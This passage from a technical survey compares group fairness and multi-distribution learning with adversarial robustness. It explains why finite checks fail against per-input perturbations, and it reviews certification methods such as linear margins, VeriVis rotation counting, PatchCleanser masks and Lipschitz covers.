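With d = k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first row gives a million examples against 20,000. The saving comes from drawing more examples, over several rounds, from the distributions on which the current classifier does badly. If a perfect classifier exists, three rounds are enough to reduce dk to about d√k + k, and around log k rounds achieve the full saving. Without that assumption, Haghtalab and colleagues achieve the full saving in about √k rounds.

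Real data often lie between the two rows, because one classifier is best for every group but some labels are wrong at random. If the chance of a wrong label stays well below one half, learning a single distribution still takes only about d/ε examples. One might therefore hope to learn k distributions with (d + k)/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this is impossible. When a quarter of labels are wrong, the number of examples must be at least of order

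d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term is the number of examples needed for testing. The algorithm trains on a mixture of the distributions, which produces a classifier that is good on at least half of them. It must then identify those distributions so that training can continue on the rest. If a quarter of labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier appears to err 25% of the time, and the test must distinguish that rate from 26%. Random variation in an error rate measured on m examples is about 1/√m, so detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² examples from each of the k distributions.

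The only way to avoid the k/ε² barrier is to learn each distribution separately, which takes dk/ε examples. For 100 distributions and ε = 0.01, testing takes about a million examples. If d = 10, separate learning takes only 100,000, so sharing data isn't worthwhile. If d = 1,000, separate learning takes ten million, and sharing needs far fewer examples. The lower bound holds even if the learner may output a different classifier for each distribution.

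### When there are too many groups to list

Checking ten groups is manageable, but checking only a short list of groups can miss unfairness. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population divided equally by race (black or white) and gender, with the two independent of each other. A classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It passes a check on men, women, black people and white people because it accepts half of each group, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man.

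Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define over a billion combinations, and a family of groups such as "everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold" is infinite. Kearns and colleagues require fairness over all groups in such a family at once. They measure a violation by multiplying a group's share of the population by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. For black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by the share gives little weight to tiny groups, whose rates cannot be estimated well from a sample.

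The amount of data needed to check fairness across a family of groups depends on the family's VC dimension, not on the number of groups. Two groups that contain the same people from a sample of size m are indistinguishable on that sample, so a family with VC dimension v has at most about m^v distinguishable groups. Kearns and colleagues show that, for a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, a sample of order (d + v)/ε², up to logarithms, is enough to estimate the fairness violation for every group and every classifier to within ε. Groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes have a VC dimension of 19. The family of all possible groups has no finite VC dimension, because it includes every set of people, even the set the classifier mislabels.

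Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023) use similar games in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* to meet a related requirement, that events given a probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time within every group. Their sample size also depends on the VC dimension of the family of groups instead of the number of groups.

The worst group can be hard to find even with enough data. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a classifier (finding a group with a large violation if one exists) is as hard as a well-known learning problem. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people. If it treats some group unusually, membership in that group helps predict its decisions. In the example, the rule "accepted unless a black woman" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly. Conversely, if a rule based on membership in some group predicts the decisions better than a coin flip, that group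 or its complement has a violation at least half as large as the rule's advantage over the coin flip.

An auditor must therefore solve weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance whenever some rule in a class does so noticeably. Under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time, even for simple classes such as combinations of attributes or thresholds on weighted sums.

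This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often work on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfair groups over 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and trained classifiers that were approximately fair to all the groups the search could find. But a heuristic audit that finds no violation proves little about fairness, just as a failed attack proves little about an image classifier's robustness.

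### Covering infinitely many reweightings

Another way to handle an infinite family is to replace it with a finite set that contains a close approximation to every member. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, do this for reweightings of a dataset, which give the n training examples weights that sum to 1. They were motivated by a classifier trained on records of criminal defendants. Its acceptance rates differed between racial groups by at most 0.02 on the original data, but by at least 0.2 after a reweighting that left each feature's distribution almost unchanged.

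The mixture argument does not apply directly here because a group's acceptance rate, the weight of its accepted members divided by the group's total weight, is not linear in the weights. Mandal and colleagues instead round each weight up to the next value on a scale where each value is a fixed percentage larger than the last. This changes each weight only slightly, so the acceptance rates also change only slightly. With 1% steps, they prove that the acceptance gap under any weighting is at most 0.04 above the largest gap under a rounded weighting.

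The resulting cover is finite but enormous. With 2,000 examples and steps of 1%, each weight has about 1,300 possible values, which gives up to about 10^6200 rounded weightings. Mandal and colleagues avoid listing them by first fixing the total weight of each group. The gap is then linear in the individual weights, so a linear program can find the worst weighting. They repeat this for a grid of possible totals. When the number of groups is fixed, the number of linear programs grows only like a power of log n. The learner then adjusts the classifier against the worst weighting, as in the game with a regulator.

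Fairness under every possible weighting is very strict. If a classifier accepts one person from one group and rejects one person from another, a weighting that ignores everybody else produces a gap of 1 between the groups. Only classifiers that treat almost everyone alike could pass. Mandal and colleagues' experiments measured fairness under a milder adversary, who could change each weight only by a limited percentage and had to keep the groups' total weights fixed. As this percentage increased, their classifiers' unfairness grew more slowly than other methods' did, but they lost up to 5% to 10% in accuracy on the original data.

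## Why the same reduction fails for input perturbations

With a fixed list of groups, one check per group is enough for fairness. It is tempting to treat perturbations the same way. Think of each perturbation as a rule that applies to any input, such as "rotate by five degrees" or "add this pattern of pixel changes". The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The list contains every perturbation the adversary can use.
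2. For each perturbation on the list, the classifier's error is small when that perturbation alters every input.
3. Therefore the classifier's robust error is small.

Both premises can be true while the robust error is 100%. Premise 2 concerns an adversary who commits to one perturbation before seeing any inputs, but the definition of robust error allows a stronger adversary, who picks a perturbation for each input after seeing it.

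### Choosing before or after seeing the input

Suppose there are only two equally likely inputs, A and B, and two possible perturbations. The classifier fails on A only under perturbation 1 and on B only under perturbation 2.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Worst change for this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Input B | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Error | 50% | 50% | 100% |

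Each change alone causes an error of 50%, but an adversary who uses change 1 on A and change 2 on B causes an error of 100%. The gap can be wider when there are more changes. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and 1,000 changes, and the classifier fails on each input under only one change, which is different for every input. Each change alone then causes an error of 0.1%, but the robust error is still 100%.

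Write δ(x) for the result of applying perturbation δ to x. For any classifier h,

max over δ of E[ 1{h(δ(x)) ≠ y} ] ≤ E[ max over δ of 1{h(δ(x)) ≠ y} ]

The left side is the error under the most harmful single perturbation, and the right side is the robust error. The inequality holds because the worst perturbation for an input harms it at least as much as any fixed perturbation does. The sides are equal if one perturbation is the worst for every input.

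The mixture argument for groups avoids this problem because changing the groups' shares changes only how much each group counts, not the classifier's loss on any individual patient. An adversary who perturbs inputs changes those losses, separately for each input.

Real image classifiers show a large gap of this kind. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 30 degrees. A standard network labelled 92.6% of the images correctly before rotation and 75.4% after random rotations. When they tried 31 angles on each image and kept the worst, accuracy fell to 24.7%. The average error over angles was about 25%, while the robust error was at least 75%. When they also shifted the images slightly, accuracy was 60.9% for random combinations of rotation and shift, and 2.8% for the worst of 775 combinations.

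Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks on randomly rotated and shifted images, a natural way to satisfy premise 2. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under random rotations rose to 91.1%, almost the level for unrotated images, but accuracy under the worst rotation reached only 76.3%. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the same training raised worst-rotation accuracy from 45.0% to 47.3%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised worst-rotation accuracy further, to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and 61.1% on ImageNet.

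Premise 2 does describe a real threat, the universal perturbation. Someone who sticks a transparent film on a camera lens, for example, must use the same pattern for every photograph. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the inequality above to explain why defending against this threat with ordinary adversarial training considerably reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. Ordinary adversarial training protects against an adversary who can tailor the perturbation to each image. The paper instead proposes searching for one perturbation to use on several training images, which gives a tighter upper bound on the error that a universal perturbation can cause.

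### Rotations of a circle

In the next example, the error under any single perturbation is zero. The inputs are points spread uniformly around a circle, and the correct label is always 0. The adversary can rotate a point by any angle. The classifier gives label 1 to the point at 90 degrees and label 0 to every other point.

Rotating inputs by a fixed 30 degrees causes a mistake only on the input at 60 degrees, which moves to 90 degrees, the one point the classifier mislabels. A random input lands exactly at 60 degrees with probability zero. Every other fixed rotation also causes a mistake on only one input, so each has zero error. But an adversary who sees the input x can rotate it by 90 − x degrees, which always moves it to the mislabeled point, so the robust error is 100%.

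A finite list of rotations would be harmless here. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For k perturbations this gives

robust error ≤ error under δ₁ + error under δ₂ + … + error under δ_k

On the circle every term of the bound is zero, so the robust error against any finite list of rotations is zero. The same holds for a countably infinite list, such as all rotations by a rational number of degrees. The bound does not extend to all rotations, because they are uncountable and probabilities add up only over countable collections. The first premise fails because the rotations cannot be written as a list.

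Even a continuous score can produce a classifier that errs at a single point, if the score reaches the threshold only at 90 degrees. The same problem arises when the errors fill a small arc. Suppose the classifier mislabels 0.1% of the circle. Each rotation then causes an error of 0.1%, so ten rotations cause a robust error of at most 1%. A thousand rotations, spaced 0.36 degrees apart, can bring every input into the arc and raise the robust error to 100%. A finite list of rotations is enough to expose this failure because the arc has some width, but the failure can't be detected from the small error under each rotation alone.

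The union bound therefore helps only if the error under each perturbation is small compared with 1/k. For the roughly 10^3780 patterns of pixel changes counted earlier in an l-infinity ball, the bound can guarantee a robust error of 1% only if the error under each pattern averages less than about 10^−3782. No realistic test set could confirm an error rate that low. For a continuous ball, the sum has infinitely many terms, and the bound gives no information.

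### Selection maps

Robust error can still be written as a worst case over distributions, as in group fairness. A selection map T picks one member of U(x) for each example (x, y), so it describes an adversary's whole strategy. Applying T to every example drawn from D produces a new distribution, and the classifier's ordinary error on that distribution is its error against this strategy. The robust error is the highest such error:

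R_U(h; D) = sup over T of E[ 1{h(T(x, y)) ≠ y} ]

No strategy can cause a larger error on an example than the worst member of U(x) does, so the right side cannot exceed the robust error. Choosing the worst member for every example is also a strategy, and its error equals the robust error.

With infinitely many inputs, the combined choice must also be measurable. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* gives conditions under which definitions based on selection maps agree with those based on per-input maxima. It also considers adversaries who choose at random from U(x) and adversaries who shift the whole distribution of inputs. The infinity-Wasserstein distance measures the size of these shifts. Two distributions are within ε of each other if one can be turned into the other without moving any probability by more than ε. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the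 worst expected loss over all distributions within a given distance equals the expected loss when an adversary moves each input by up to that distance.

Each selection map thus plays the part that a group plays in the mixture argument. A random mixture of strategies can do no more harm than the worst strategy in it, so that argument still holds. The trouble is the number of strategies. With k perturbations and n examples there are k^n selection maps, because the adversary makes a separate choice for each example. In the example with A and B there are four:

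| Change used on A | Change used on B | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |

Premise 2 covers only the first and last rows. With 31 angles and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the table would have about 10^14,914 rows, and premise 2 would cover only 31 of them. If the perturbation sets are continuous, even one example has infinitely many selection maps.

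With 31 angles and 10,000 training images, an attacker can find the worst of the 10^14,914 maps in 310,000 checks, because the worst angle for one image does not depend on the angles used on the others. Training a classifier by reusing the learner-regulator game, with one "group" for each map, is harder. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the k^n maps for k angles and n images take n times as many rounds as k groups would. Here, with ε = 0.01, that is about 170 million rounds. A reweighting algorithm that keeps separate weights for each image avoids the factor n, but its bound still grows with k and is useless for a continuum of perturbations.

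Long lists of groups are much less of a problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained a face classifier on 64 groups, defined by combinations of attributes, although only four mattered for the test. The classifier still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of those four. The number of groups stays at 64 however many photographs the dataset contains, while each new photograph multiplies the number of selection maps by k.

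More data therefore does not settle which strategies matter. If every input has at least two perturbed versions, then for any n inputs, the maps can choose between two versions of each in all 2^n combinations. In VC terms, the family of maps is as rich as the family of all possible groups, which is too rich for a sample to represent. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes the same obstacle in terms of the classifier h. Robust error is ordinary error under a shifted distribution, but the shift depends on h, so theorems about a fixed distribution do not apply directly. The paper proposes bounding the error over a Wasserstein ball that contains every such shifted distribution.

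Selection maps can also help in designing attacks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who may move inputs any distance but incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance. Suppose an attack moves two images of the same class to new positions. Swapping their destinations leaves the total loss unchanged, so if the swap reduces the total penalty, the original penalty was unnecessarily high. This often happens when attacks treat each image separately. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore train one network to represent the entire map, with a structure that rules out penalty-reducing swaps. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and robot-style control tasks, training against these maps gave the best overall robustness of the methods they compared. With a hard limit on distance and no penalty, the choices for different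 images are independent, and swapping doesn't improve the attack.

### Recognising the perturbation

A hospital can often read a patient's group from the record, but a classifier isn't told how the adversary perturbed an input. In the circle example, the adversary rotates every input to 90 degrees, so the classifier cannot determine the rotation or the original position from the point it receives.

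Some perturbations do leave traces that can help identify their type. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses these traces in a two-stage system called PROTECTOR. The first stage predicts whether the attacker used an l1 (measured by the sum of the absolute changes), l2 or l-infinity perturbation. The second stage passes the image to a classifier trained against that type. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences by over 5% against attackers who could use any of the three types.

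Specialists are used because one network often cannot resist several types of perturbation well. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defines an extreme case, mutually exclusive perturbations. With two labels, no classifier can then have an average error below one half over both types. A classifier that resists one type perfectly and always fails under the other already achieves one half. The paper also defines the error against an adversary who picks the worst type for each input, and describes this as more suitable for security than the average. The order of choice therefore matters even with two or three types.

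An adversary can also attack the first stage. Maini and colleagues argue that this involves a trade-off, because a perturbation that disguises its type must still fool the specialist that receives it. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) analyses models in which a router sends each input to a specialist. The specialists can withstand noise better than a single dense model if the router chooses correctly, but they can do harm if an added signal makes an input look as if it belongs to another specialist. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025), which studies networks of linked items, trains the router to lower its confidence in the original prediction when the specialists disagree strongly about an item, and to steer that item towards specialists with other answers.

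*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) also reports better results than earlier adversarial training against a union of perturbation types. However, none of these systems reduces the problem to finitely many perturbations. Sorting attacks into three types still leaves each specialist with an infinite set of perturbations, all of which it must resist.

There is also a general reason to be cautious about detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers systems that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Suppose such a system labels clean inputs correctly and, for every perturbation of size up to ε, either rejects the result or labels it correctly. One can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

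1. Given an input x′, search the ball of radius ε/2 around it for a point that the system accepts.
2. Output the system's label for that point.

If x′ is within ε/2 of a clean input x, the search must succeed, because x itself is in the ball. Any accepted point in the ball is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the new classifier needs no additional training data. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which is a good reason to doubt those results. The theorem does not apply directly to PROTECTOR, which guesses the type of attack and rejects no inputs. But its measured accuracy under attack, like any classifier's, is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

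### Individual fairness is also an infinite requirement

The contrast drawn so far is with group fairness. Individual fairness has the same structure as robustness. In its usual form, the difference between two people's predictions must be at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. Taturyan and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition on maps. For every distance ρ, every person x and every map T that moves nobody by more than ρ,

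d(h(x), h(T(x))) ≤ Lρ

where d measures the difference between two predictions. The maps T are selection maps for balls of radius ρ. Individual fairness offers no pair of extreme cases like the two single-group populations, because the most harmful direction to move in can differ from person to person.

Suppose a bank's classifier outputs the probability of approving a loan, and L = 2. The approval probabilities of two applicants at a distance of 0.1 can then differ by at most 0.2. If an applicant's probability is 0.8 and the bank approves everyone above 0.5, no input change smaller than 0.15 can reverse the decision. A strict enough form of individual fairness therefore also provides robustness for people well away from the threshold.

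Individual fairness does not depend on whether answers are correct. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it perfectly, but has high robust error if the correct answers vary. Individual fairness also applies to every possible pair of people, while robustness concerns only perturbations of inputs that D produces. For yes-or-no decisions with L = 2, any two people closer than 0.5 must receive the same decision, and if a chain of such steps connects the whole population, everyone must receive the same one. A robust classifier, by contrast, can change its label in the empty space between two classes.

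### Robustness within each group

When groups and perturbations are combined, the finite method extends to the groups but not to the perturbations. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system has an average robust error of 1%. If all the failures fall on adjacent frames of video, the car may fail to detect an object at a critical moment. Treating nearby frames as a group would reveal this concentration of failures.

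They define the robust loss of h on group j as

ℓ_j(h) = average over (x, y) in group j of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ]

and then minimise the largest ℓ_j(h). The maximum over perturbations stays inside the average, so the adversary still chooses separately for each input. Once h is fixed, each example has a robust loss of 0 or 1, and the mixture argument works on these numbers as it does on any other loss. It removes the need to check every mixture of groups. It does nothing to simplify the maximum over U(x), which Ahmadi and colleagues handle by assuming that each perturbation set has at most k members.

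Their algorithm nests two games. In each round of the outer game, an inner algorithm trains a classifier with low robust loss under the current group weights. The outer game then lowers the weights of the groups on which this classifier did well. Let V be the lowest worst-group robust loss that any single classifier in the class achieves on the training data. For g groups, Ahmadi and colleagues state that about 9 ln g / ε² rounds are enough for two guarantees:

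- If the system picks one round's classifier at random for each input, the expected robust loss on every group is at most V + ε.
- If the system takes a majority vote of all the rounds' classifiers, the robust loss on every group is at most 2(V + ε).

The factor of 2 comes from the vote. A vote can fail on an example only if at least half of the voters fail on it. If the voters fail on 10% of a group's examples on average, at most 20% of the examples can have that many failing voters.

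The proof seems to omit a second factor of 2. Each round's classifier is itself a vote of classifiers from the inner algorithm, and a vote can be worse than its members. Suppose each of three classifiers is right on a different one of three examples and wrong on the other two. Each has a loss of 2/3, but their vote is wrong on all three. Ahmadi and colleagues allow for this in their theorem about a single group but not in the step that extends it to several. Including the missing factor gives bounds of about 2V for the random choice and 4V for the vote.

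The guarantee also compares every group with V, so if one group has an unavoidable robust loss of 30%, the guarantee for an easy group is no better than 30%. Earlier work on ordinary loss compares each group with the best classifier for that group. In return for this weaker guarantee, the new method can make predictions without being given an input's group. This is useful if the groups are legally protected, or if they are the objects that the classifier is supposed to recognise.

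The method also requires a lot of computation: with ten groups, 1,000 perturbations per input and ε = 0.1, the proof uses about 2,100 outer rounds with 25,000 inner rounds each, or 52 million training runs. Ahmadi and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and do not recommend it for neural networks.

Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, tried a less compute-intensive version on neural networks. Each training step draws a group, perturbs a batch of its images within an l-infinity radius of 2/255, and updates the group weights using the loss on the perturbed images. The search for perturbations also takes larger steps for groups with larger weights. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with and without an attack.

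| Training method | Waterbirds, no attack | Waterbirds, attack | CelebA, no attack | CelebA, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 2.2% | 70.5% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial | 75.2% | 55.5% | 73.0% | 37.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.2% | 17.8% | 86.6% | 5.5% |
| Joint | 89.1% | 64.5% | 86.6% | 83.8% |

Group DRO greatly improved the worst group's accuracy on clean images, but that group's accuracy under attack on CelebA was only 5.5%, so solving the finite problem gave little protection against the infinite one. Adversarial training alone averaged 95.1% accuracy under attack on CelebA, slightly above the joint method's 93.5%, but its worst group reached only 37.7%.

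The CelebA result is good evidence that the two kinds of training complement each other, but there are reasons to doubt the exact figures. On Waterbirds, Chiu and Ma report that the joint method has an average accuracy under attack of 33.6%, but 64.5% for its worst group. An average cannot be lower than its smallest component, so the two figures cannot describe the same network under the same attack. The attack may also have been weak. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Chiu and Ma measured 22.3% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network and 79.2% for an adversarially trained one, whereas Robey and colleagues measured 1.25% and 47.07%.

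Results also differ when the groups are the classes, such as cats and trucks. In Chiu and Ma's CIFAR-10 test, the joint method raised the worst class's accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 61.3%. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports that applying distributionally robust optimisation directly to adversarial training is too pessimistic and often does no better than adversarial training alone.

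## When an infinite set of perturbations can be replaced by a finite one

For some classifiers and perturbation sets, finitely many checks are enough to prove that the classifier labels every member of U(x) correctly. Each of these reductions works only under a specific condition, such as that the score is linear or that a mask can erase the patch.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w · x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It outputs the sign of the score, so with labels y = +1 and −1, it is right when the margin y(w · x + b) is positive.

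In an l-infinity ball of radius ε, the worst perturbation is the one Goodfellow and colleagues used, which moves every input value by the full ε in the harmful direction. Changing x_i by δ_i changes the margin by y w_i δ_i, so each move costs ε|w_i| and the lowest margin in the ball is

y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ = |w_1| + … + |w_n| is the l1 norm of the weights.

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −4) and bias b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0), labeled +1, a score of 3. The l1 norm of the weights is 7, so an l∞ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most 7ε. At ε = 0.3 the worst score is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, so the classifier labels every point in the ball correctly. At ε = 0.5 the worst score is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which the adversary reaches by moving the input to (0.5, 0.5). The classifier is robust at this input up to a radius of 3/7, or about 0.43.

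For other balls, only the norm of the weights changes. For an l2 ball, it is the l2 norm of w, which is 5 here and gives a radius of 0.6. For an l1 ball, it is the largest absolute weight, which is 4 and gives a radius of 0.75.

In this special case, the worst perturbation depends on the label but not on x, so two perturbations, one for each label, determine the robust error over the whole distribution. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the worst perturbation varies with x, but one can still find it one pixel at a time.

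### Corners of a box

A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point in an l-infinity ball is a weighted average of the ball's corners, so a convex loss reaches its maximum over the ball at a corner. The mixture argument for groups uses the same reasoning, with groups in place of corners.

Checking every corner is practical only when there are few of them. An l-infinity ball in n dimensions has 2^n corners, or about 10^925 for an image of 3,072 numbers. An l1 ball has only 2n corners, each of which changes a single number by the full amount allowed, so 6,144 checks are enough for the same image. An l2 ball has no corners, and any point on its surface could be the worst perturbation.

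Common losses are convex in the input for a linear classifier but not for a neural network. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the score |z| − 0.5 for an input z. On the interval from −1 to 1, the score is 0.5 at both ends but −0.5 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss the error.

### All norms between two norms

The adversary may also be free to choose the norm. For each p ≥ 1, the l_p norm of a change v is (|v_1|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p), so there are infinitely many kinds of ball. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proves that guarantees for the l1 and l-infinity balls imply a guarantee for every l_p norm in between.

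The l1 ball has its corners along the axes, and the l-infinity ball has its corners in diagonal directions. Their union is a star-like shape with notches, and only a small l2 ball fits inside it. A linear classifier, however, gives the same label to every input on one side of a flat boundary. If both balls lie on that side, so does every line segment between them. A robustness guarantee for both balls therefore extends to their convex hull, which is the union with its notches filled in.

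For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use an l1 ball of radius 2 and an l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. By their formulas, the largest l2 ball inside the union of the two has a radius of about 0.037, while their convex hull contains one of radius 0.125, which is roughly the square root of the product of the two original radii, regardless of the number of pixels. Any classifier that is robust in both original balls is also robust in the smaller l2 ball. For a ReLU network, which is linear within each of many regions of the input space, this robustness extends to the larger l2 ball if no boundary between regions cuts through either original ball.

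Croce and Hein therefore trained networks with a penalty that pushes these boundaries away from the training images. They certified 35.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations together, and at most 2% with any other training method they tried. However, their method raised the error on unperturbed images to 47.0%, from 23.3% with standard training. Their network may be easier to certify without being more robust, since attacks succeeded on 63.8% of images, compared with 57.1% for a network adversarially trained against all three norms.

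### Transformations on a pixel grid

An angle of rotation can take infinitely many values, but rotating a digital image produces only finitely many distinct images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in a tool called VeriVis. Rotating an image moves each pixel along a circle around the centre, and the software then rounds the new position to the nearest point on the grid. The output changes only when some pixel crosses a line halfway between two grid positions. All angles between consecutive crossings produce the same image, so VeriVis calculates where the crossings occur and tests one angle for each distinct image.

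The table applies their counting rules to a grey image of 299 by 299 pixels with 256 levels.

| Transformation | Distinct images, at most |
|---|---|
| Reflection | 3 |
| Change of brightness | 511 |
| Fixed 50 × 50 pattern placed anywhere | 62,500 |
| Change of contrast | 65,536 |
| Rotation by up to 2 degrees either way | 95,496 |
| Arbitrary change to every pixel | about 10^215,299 |

The method is practical when one or two parameters control the whole image. Combining rotation with brightness already gives up to 49 million images, and if every pixel can vary separately, the list of images becomes too long to be useful.

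Pei and colleagues tested 15 vision systems, including commercial services that they could only query. They found violations in all of them, but on average could verify 31.7% of the test images. An image classifier passes their test if its top label after the transformation was among its top few labels before it, so it can pass with a label that is stable but wrong. The guarantee also covers only images that this particular rotation procedure can produce. It does not cover the different images produced by software that blends neighbouring pixels or by tilting a camera.

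### Patches and masks

A patch attacker controls every pixel in a small region and can put that region anywhere in the image, for example by sticking a printed square on an object. The patch has too many possible contents to list, but a mask that covers the whole patch removes it whatever it contains. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses such masks in a defence that works with any image classifier.

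The defender first needs a set of masks in which at least one fully covers the patch, wherever the patch is. If neighbouring masks are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, a mask width of p + s − 1 is enough. A 32 by 32 pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions on a 224 by 224 pixel image. Thirty-six masks of 64 by 64 pixels, arranged in a six by six grid and spaced at most 33 pixels apart, cover all of them.

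One of the 36 masked images is then free of the patch, but the defender does not know which. The algorithm finds out by masking twice:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, and add each of the 36 masks on top of it. If all 36 new labels agree, output that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, output the majority label from step 1.

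To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues check that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks. That takes 666 checks. If all succeed, the algorithm cannot output a wrong label for any patch:

- In step 1, at least one mask removes the patch and produces the correct label, so a unanimous label must be correct.
- In step 2, one of the added masks removes the patch, so a unanimous label must again be correct.
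- Step 3 could output a wrong label only if the majority were wrong. But then the mask that removes the patch would be in the minority with the correct label. It would pass the test in step 2, because every added mask would fall on an image without a patch, and the algorithm would have stopped there.

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, this method certified 62.1% of test images, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, about one percentage point below the undefended network. The method took 672 milliseconds per image, while a faster setting took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) addresses this trade-off between computation and robustness, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels.

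The guarantee depends on knowing the largest patch the attacker might use. If the patch can be any rectangle covering at most 1% of the image, rather than only a square, the defense needs masks of six shapes. In a test on 500 images, allowing rectangles lowered the share of images certified from 68.2% to 49.8%. The share fell to 45.8% with two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% patch.

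A finite list of masks also does not make training simple. Xiang and colleagues add masked images to the training data and minimise the ordinary error, which can produce a much less robust classifier than necessary when no classifier is perfect. In one case of a construction by Ahmadi and colleagues, there are 100 positive and 100 negative inputs, each with 100 masked versions. Masking moves one version of each of 99 positive inputs, and all 100 versions of one negative input, to the point 0. Labelling 0 negative causes 99 mistakes and labelling it positive causes 100, so training chooses negative. The robust error, which is the share of inputs with at least one mislabelled version, is then 49.5% (99 of 200), compared with 0.5% if 0 were labelled positive.

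### Covers need a margin

Unlike a mask, which removes the attacker's influence completely, a cover only puts a test point near every perturbation. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly at 601 angles, from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 0.1, may still fail at 12.34 degrees. Of those angles, 41 lie between −2 and 2 degrees, a range in which rotation can produce up to 95,496 distinct images by the VeriVis count.

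Correct labels on a cover do prove robustness if the classifier is right by a wide enough margin and its scores cannot change too fast. For a classifier with several labels, let m(z) be the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. Suppose that m changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is called a Lipschitz constant), and that every member of U(x) lies within r of some point in the cover. The condition is then

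m(c) > L r for every point c in the cover

For any z in U(x) with nearest cover point c, m(z) ≥ m(c) − L r > 0, so the classifier labels z correctly.

With steps of 0.1 degrees, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a tested one. If the margin changes by at most 2 per degree, a margin above 0.1 at all 601 angles proves robustness for the whole range. A smallest margin of 0.08 would not be enough, but steps of 0.05 degrees, or 1,201 angles, would prove robustness if the margins at the new angles were no smaller. The bound on how fast the margin changes must come from an analysis of the classifier and the rotation, because an estimate from the tested angles could miss a sudden change between them. The rotation must also change the image smoothly, since rounding makes the margin jump.

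For an l-infinity ball of radius ε around an image of 3,072 numbers, even a coarse cover is infeasible. Testing two values for each number, ε/2 above and below the original, takes 2^3072 points, or about 10^925, to put every perturbation within ε/2 of a tested point. The original image alone is already a cover with r = ε, so all these points only halve the margin that the proof needs. In general, reducing r to ε/k takes k^n points in n dimensions, so each halving of r multiplies the work by about 10^925 for this image, whereas halving the step between angles only doubles it.

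### Finitely many constraints in convex training problems

Perturbations also appear as constraints in training. Suppose one wants the linear classifier with the smallest weights that gives every perturbed training image a margin of at least 1. The classifier has finitely many parameters θ, but each member of each perturbation set adds a constraint. Such a problem is called a semi-infinite program:

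minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ, ω) ≤ 0 for every ω in Ω

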